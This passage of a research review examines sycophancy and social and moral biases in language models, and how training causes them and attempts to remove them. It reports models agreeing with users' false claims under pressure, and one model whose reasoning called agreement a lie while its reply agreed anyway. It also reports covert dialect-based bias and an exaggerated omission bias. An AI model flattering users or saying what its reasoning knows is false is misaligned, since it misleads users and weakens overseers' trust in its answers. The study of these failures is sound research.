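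This can happen even if raters don't prefer falsehoods. Suppose they compare a correct answer that contradicts the user with a wrong answer that agrees. When they notice the error, which happens 20% of the time, they choose the correct answer. The rest of the time they can't tell which is right, and they choose the agreeable answer in 70% of cases. The wrong answer then wins 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of the comparisons. Training an assistant hard to maximize its predicted rating could turn this slight preference into a habit of agreeing almost every time. If raters noticed more than about 29% of the errors, the correct answer would win most comparisons.

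In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This is good evidence that training on user approval can increase sycophancy in a deployed model. But the update also included several other changes that OpenAI thought might have contributed, so it was not a controlled experiment.

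### Sycophancy before post-training

If approval were the only cause, base models would not be sycophantic. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on 741 saved copies of models from 30 lines of development, most of them from before post-training. They gave each copy a short moral story, such as one in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They then inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it, added a reply from the user and asked for a second verdict. Their main measure was

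capitulation = chance of dropping the verdict after an opposing opinion − chance of dropping it after a neutral remark

The neutral remark is needed because models also change their answers without pressure. One early version of OLMo-3 7B dropped the inserted verdict 46% of the time after a remark that expressed no opinion.

Most of the model lines capitulated before post-training, but they started at different points. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just after developers added data containing instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from the first version measured. In Apertus 8B, capitulation rose from 0.10 in the base model to 0.27 after training on example answers. Post-training raised capitulation in some lines and lowered it in others, typically by 0.11.

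Post-training had a much larger effect on *which* questions a model gave way on. Base models predicted little of the finished models' pattern. For Tülu-3 8B, Huang and Cai first accounted for the model's answers without pressure. Predicting from the version saved after preference training then removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a different model built from the same base removed only 19%. When the user gave an opposing opinion in the peanut story, the chance that Hermes-3 would drop its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own assistant, built from the same base as Hermes-3, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

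Approval therefore seems to adjust a tendency that often exists already. But a tendency that exists before post-training need not come from ordinary human writing, since developers now add instructions and example conversations to earlier stages of training. Huang and Cai could identify when sycophancy changed but not what caused the change. The inserted verdict also matters, because a model may abandon it more readily than its own answer. Huang and Cai cite another study in which base models rarely gave up their own correct answers when a user merely challenged them, while post-trained models did.

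### Is sycophancy a side effect of listening?

A useful assistant has to change its answer when a user supplies a missing fact or corrects a mistake. Shapira and colleagues propose that factual sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false claim, comes from this ability. On their account, the model treats the user's opinion as evidence but gives it too much weight.

Researchers chose multiple-choice questions that four recent models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, could answer correctly. They added a claim to the prompt that supported a wrong option, and varied who made the claim. Models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models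 that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

Models still followed an unsupported claim from the user more often than one from a neutral third party. But it made little difference whether they expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer. This is evidence against the idea that models agree only when the user can reward them. The habit could still have come from learning to win approval, since a habit learned from ratings could persist when nobody will rate the answer.

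A model that treats an opinion as evidence should change its answer most often when it is unsure. Suppose there are two options, and the user's opinion multiplies the odds of the user's option by four. A model that was 60% confident in its own answer should drop to 27% and switch, while one that was 95% confident should drop only to 83% and keep its answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found this general pattern in ten recent models. An opposing opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often on questions where a model's own answers varied than on those it always answered the same way.

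However, even on questions where Sonnet 5's earlier answers had all agreed, this pressure raised the share of answers it changed by 17.5 percentage points. Huang and Zhang also found that susceptibility to a stated opinion was almost unrelated to susceptibility to a challenge such as "Are you sure?" (average rank correlation −0.01). Sonnet 5 gave way readily to opinions but seldom to mild challenges, while Haiku 4.5 was more easily moved by challenges. A single tendency to trust the user cannot easily explain this difference.

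### Persistence and emotional pressure

Newer models usually keep a correct answer after one simple objection, but a persistent user can still argue them out of it. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an AI played a user who was confident, mistaken and unwilling to concede. It argued with each model for up to 25 turns, choosing a new argument after every reply. One set of 100 conversations concerned false factual assumptions, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and another set concerned stereotypes. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model had endorsed the false claim, or failed to state the correct position at the start.

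| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Initial ignorance explains little of this. Excluding the questions it got wrong at the start, GPT-5.6 Terra still gave way on 64% of the false facts. Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, and a human checker agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample.

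The models often gave way while their written reasoning still contained the correct position. This was true of 83% of DeepSeek's failures on false facts and half of Sonnet 5's failures for which reasoning was available. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning identified agreement as a lie and planned a correction, but the reply left the correction out. This looks more like giving in to the user than being persuaded. Emotional appeals also weakened a model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 21.6% for plain disagreement. An appeal to feelings supplies little evidence about traffic lights, so updating on evidence cannot be the whole explanation. (The AI user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals at moments when the model was already weakening.)

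Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted stereotypes better because developers explicitly train them not to endorse them. Models get no equivalent training to maintain a fact against a persistent user. If Tang and colleagues are right, this form of sycophancy is partly a bug in the training objective, and developers could reduce it by rewarding models for holding firm. But the two sets of questions differed in subject and difficulty, and models were more often wrong about the facts at the start. Confirming the explanation would require an experiment that adds the missing objective.

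### Social biases that models amplify, hide or invent

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that cleaner training text would not be enough to remove models' social biases, because models do more than reproduce that text. In their commentary on earlier research, they report that biases are usually stronger in models' output than in the training data or in people, and that models can form biases with no apparent source in the data.

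A model can amplify a pattern it learned from human text just by choosing the most likely answer. If the surgeon is "he" in 70% of stories about surgeons, a model that reproduces this proportion will write "he" 70% of the time, while one that always picks the likelier word will write it every time. Amplification counts against simple copying, because a faithful copy would have the same strength as the original, but the bias in this example would still come from human writing.

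New biases are better evidence against inheritance. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which models chose among candidates from invented social groups. The researchers controlled the candidates' quality, yet the models developed preferences for some groups. The paper's title, *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, suggests that these preferences came from how the models explored their options. For example, an employer might hire one person from each of two equally able groups. If each hire has a 50% chance of doing well, the two results will differ half the time. If the employer then hires only from the group whose hire did better, they will never discover that the groups are equal.

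People who learn from a few early results can make the same mistake, so this would be a case of convergence. The model may still have learned its strategy from human text, but it could not have learned a prejudice about a group that did not exist. A bias can also arise when models interact. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that groups of AI agents developed strong collective biases even when the individual agents showed none.

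Other biases remain hidden because models give acceptable answers to direct questions. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe research in which models spoke positively about African Americans when asked directly. But when they read identical content in African American English instead of Standard American English, they were more likely to assign the speaker a lower-status job or recommend a death sentence. Alignment training reduced the overt bias but apparently not the covert kind; it seems to have taught the models what to say about race without removing the association that affected their decisions.

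Their broader claim that biases intensify with each generation is less well supported. When Queen and Zou retested earlier findings, some social biases had weakened. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) compared 45 models on cognitive biases and found that larger size reduced biased responses by up to 39.5%, and more specific prompts reduced them by up to 14.9%. Hidden social biases may follow a different trend, but the evidence does not support a general rule that newer models are more biased.

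### Moral advice and chatbot training

The clearest evidence that post-training is a source of bias comes from moral decisions. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The models showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over acting. Most also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, a bias people did not show. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether an employee should report her company and when asked whether she should keep quiet.

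*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the cause of the biases. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. If the model had learned these biases by imitating human decisions, we would expect Centaur to show them too.

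Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use. The human raters need not have had a strong omission bias themselves. They may have preferred a cautious chatbot because advice to act seemed riskier than advice to wait. A model trained on those preferences could end up with an exaggerated human bias without copying anyone's decisions.

This result seems to conflict with the finding by Itzhak and colleagues that biases mostly originate in the base model. But the base models in their experiment scored near zero on some biases that became strong after fine-tuning. Both results could hold if the base model makes certain biases easy to learn and post-training brings them out. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of only one base model, so their experiment could not show how much the choice of base model mattered.

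### Does removing a bias cost ability?

If a bias comes from the same process as a model's good answers, removing it should be difficult or should make some good answers worse. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of repair in *CogBias*, using models from 2024. The first was an instruction to avoid the bias. The second was *steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers. They recorded this activity on pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. They then calculated the average difference between the recordings and subtracted it during new answers:

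adjusted activity = original activity − strength × average difference

The table shows results for four families of bias. The effects of the instruction are averages over the models and are measured differently for response biases, so they are not directly comparable between rows.

| Family of bias | Effect of an instruction | Reduction in bias from steering | Change in Qwen's general ability after steering |
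|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, such as anchoring | 4.4% worse | 27.9% | −19.0 points |
| Information processing, such as order effects in comparisons | 1.1% worse | 28.4% | −10.8 points |
| Social, such as stereotyping | 5.9% better | 29.7% | −0.3 points |
| Response, such as choosing the first option | 40.5% better | 26.0% | −1.1 points |

Judgement biases persisted despite instructions, which could suggest that they are deep features. Steering reduced them by similar amounts in Qwen and Llama, but it badly damaged Qwen, while Llama's average loss of ability was less than one point. Because only one of the two models lost much ability, this is weak evidence that the bias and the ability depend on each other.

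The control tests weaken the case further. Steering in a random direction also reduced bias, and the directions learned from the prompts did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of bias worked almost as well on the others, so much of the reduction may have come from disturbing the models generally. Qwen also needed a much stronger disturbance for the judgement biases than for the social ones, which could explain why it lost more ability.

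Shapira and colleagues tried a more precise repair for factual sycophancy. In each of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they identified 1,000 parameters, or *weights*, that supported it and set them to zero. This was about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen. Sycophancy fell on questions, wordings and forms of pressure that they had not used to choose the weights. Scores on tests of reading, factual knowledge and programming changed little.

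The repair did almost no harm on those tests, but it made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, even when their first answer was wrong. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size did little damage to general ability, and the repaired models could still learn a new task from examples in the prompt, so the harm was fairly specific. When the researchers searched for weights that supported updating from reliable sources, without using any examples of sycophancy, about a third of the 1,000 weights they found were among those changed in the repair.

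Larger models showed a similar trade-off without any internal modification. On a mixture of correct and incorrect suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a reliable source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it was also much less likely to change its answer when it had good reason to. Instructions against sycophancy reduced both sycophantic and justified changes.

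The repair did not consistently reduce excessive praise of users' work or excessive validation of their moral views. These forms of sycophancy may have different causes, so a repair for one may not reduce the others. Song and colleagues similarly report that cognitive biases in general often return in a new context after developers have reduced them in another.

Some biases may not be worth removing completely. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging each bias by how well it works in practice. For sycophancy, that would mean testing both whether a model accepts well-supported corrections and whether it rejects false claims.

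The trade-off may also come from the crude methods researchers have used so far. Deleting weights or telling a model to resist the user does not teach it to distinguish good evidence from bad. Shapira and colleagues think that targeted training might separate sycophancy from useful updating. Developers could test this by rewarding a model both for accepting supported corrections and for rejecting unsupported ones. If the model improved at both on unfamiliar subjects, the two behaviours would be separable, even though they now depend on some of the same weights.
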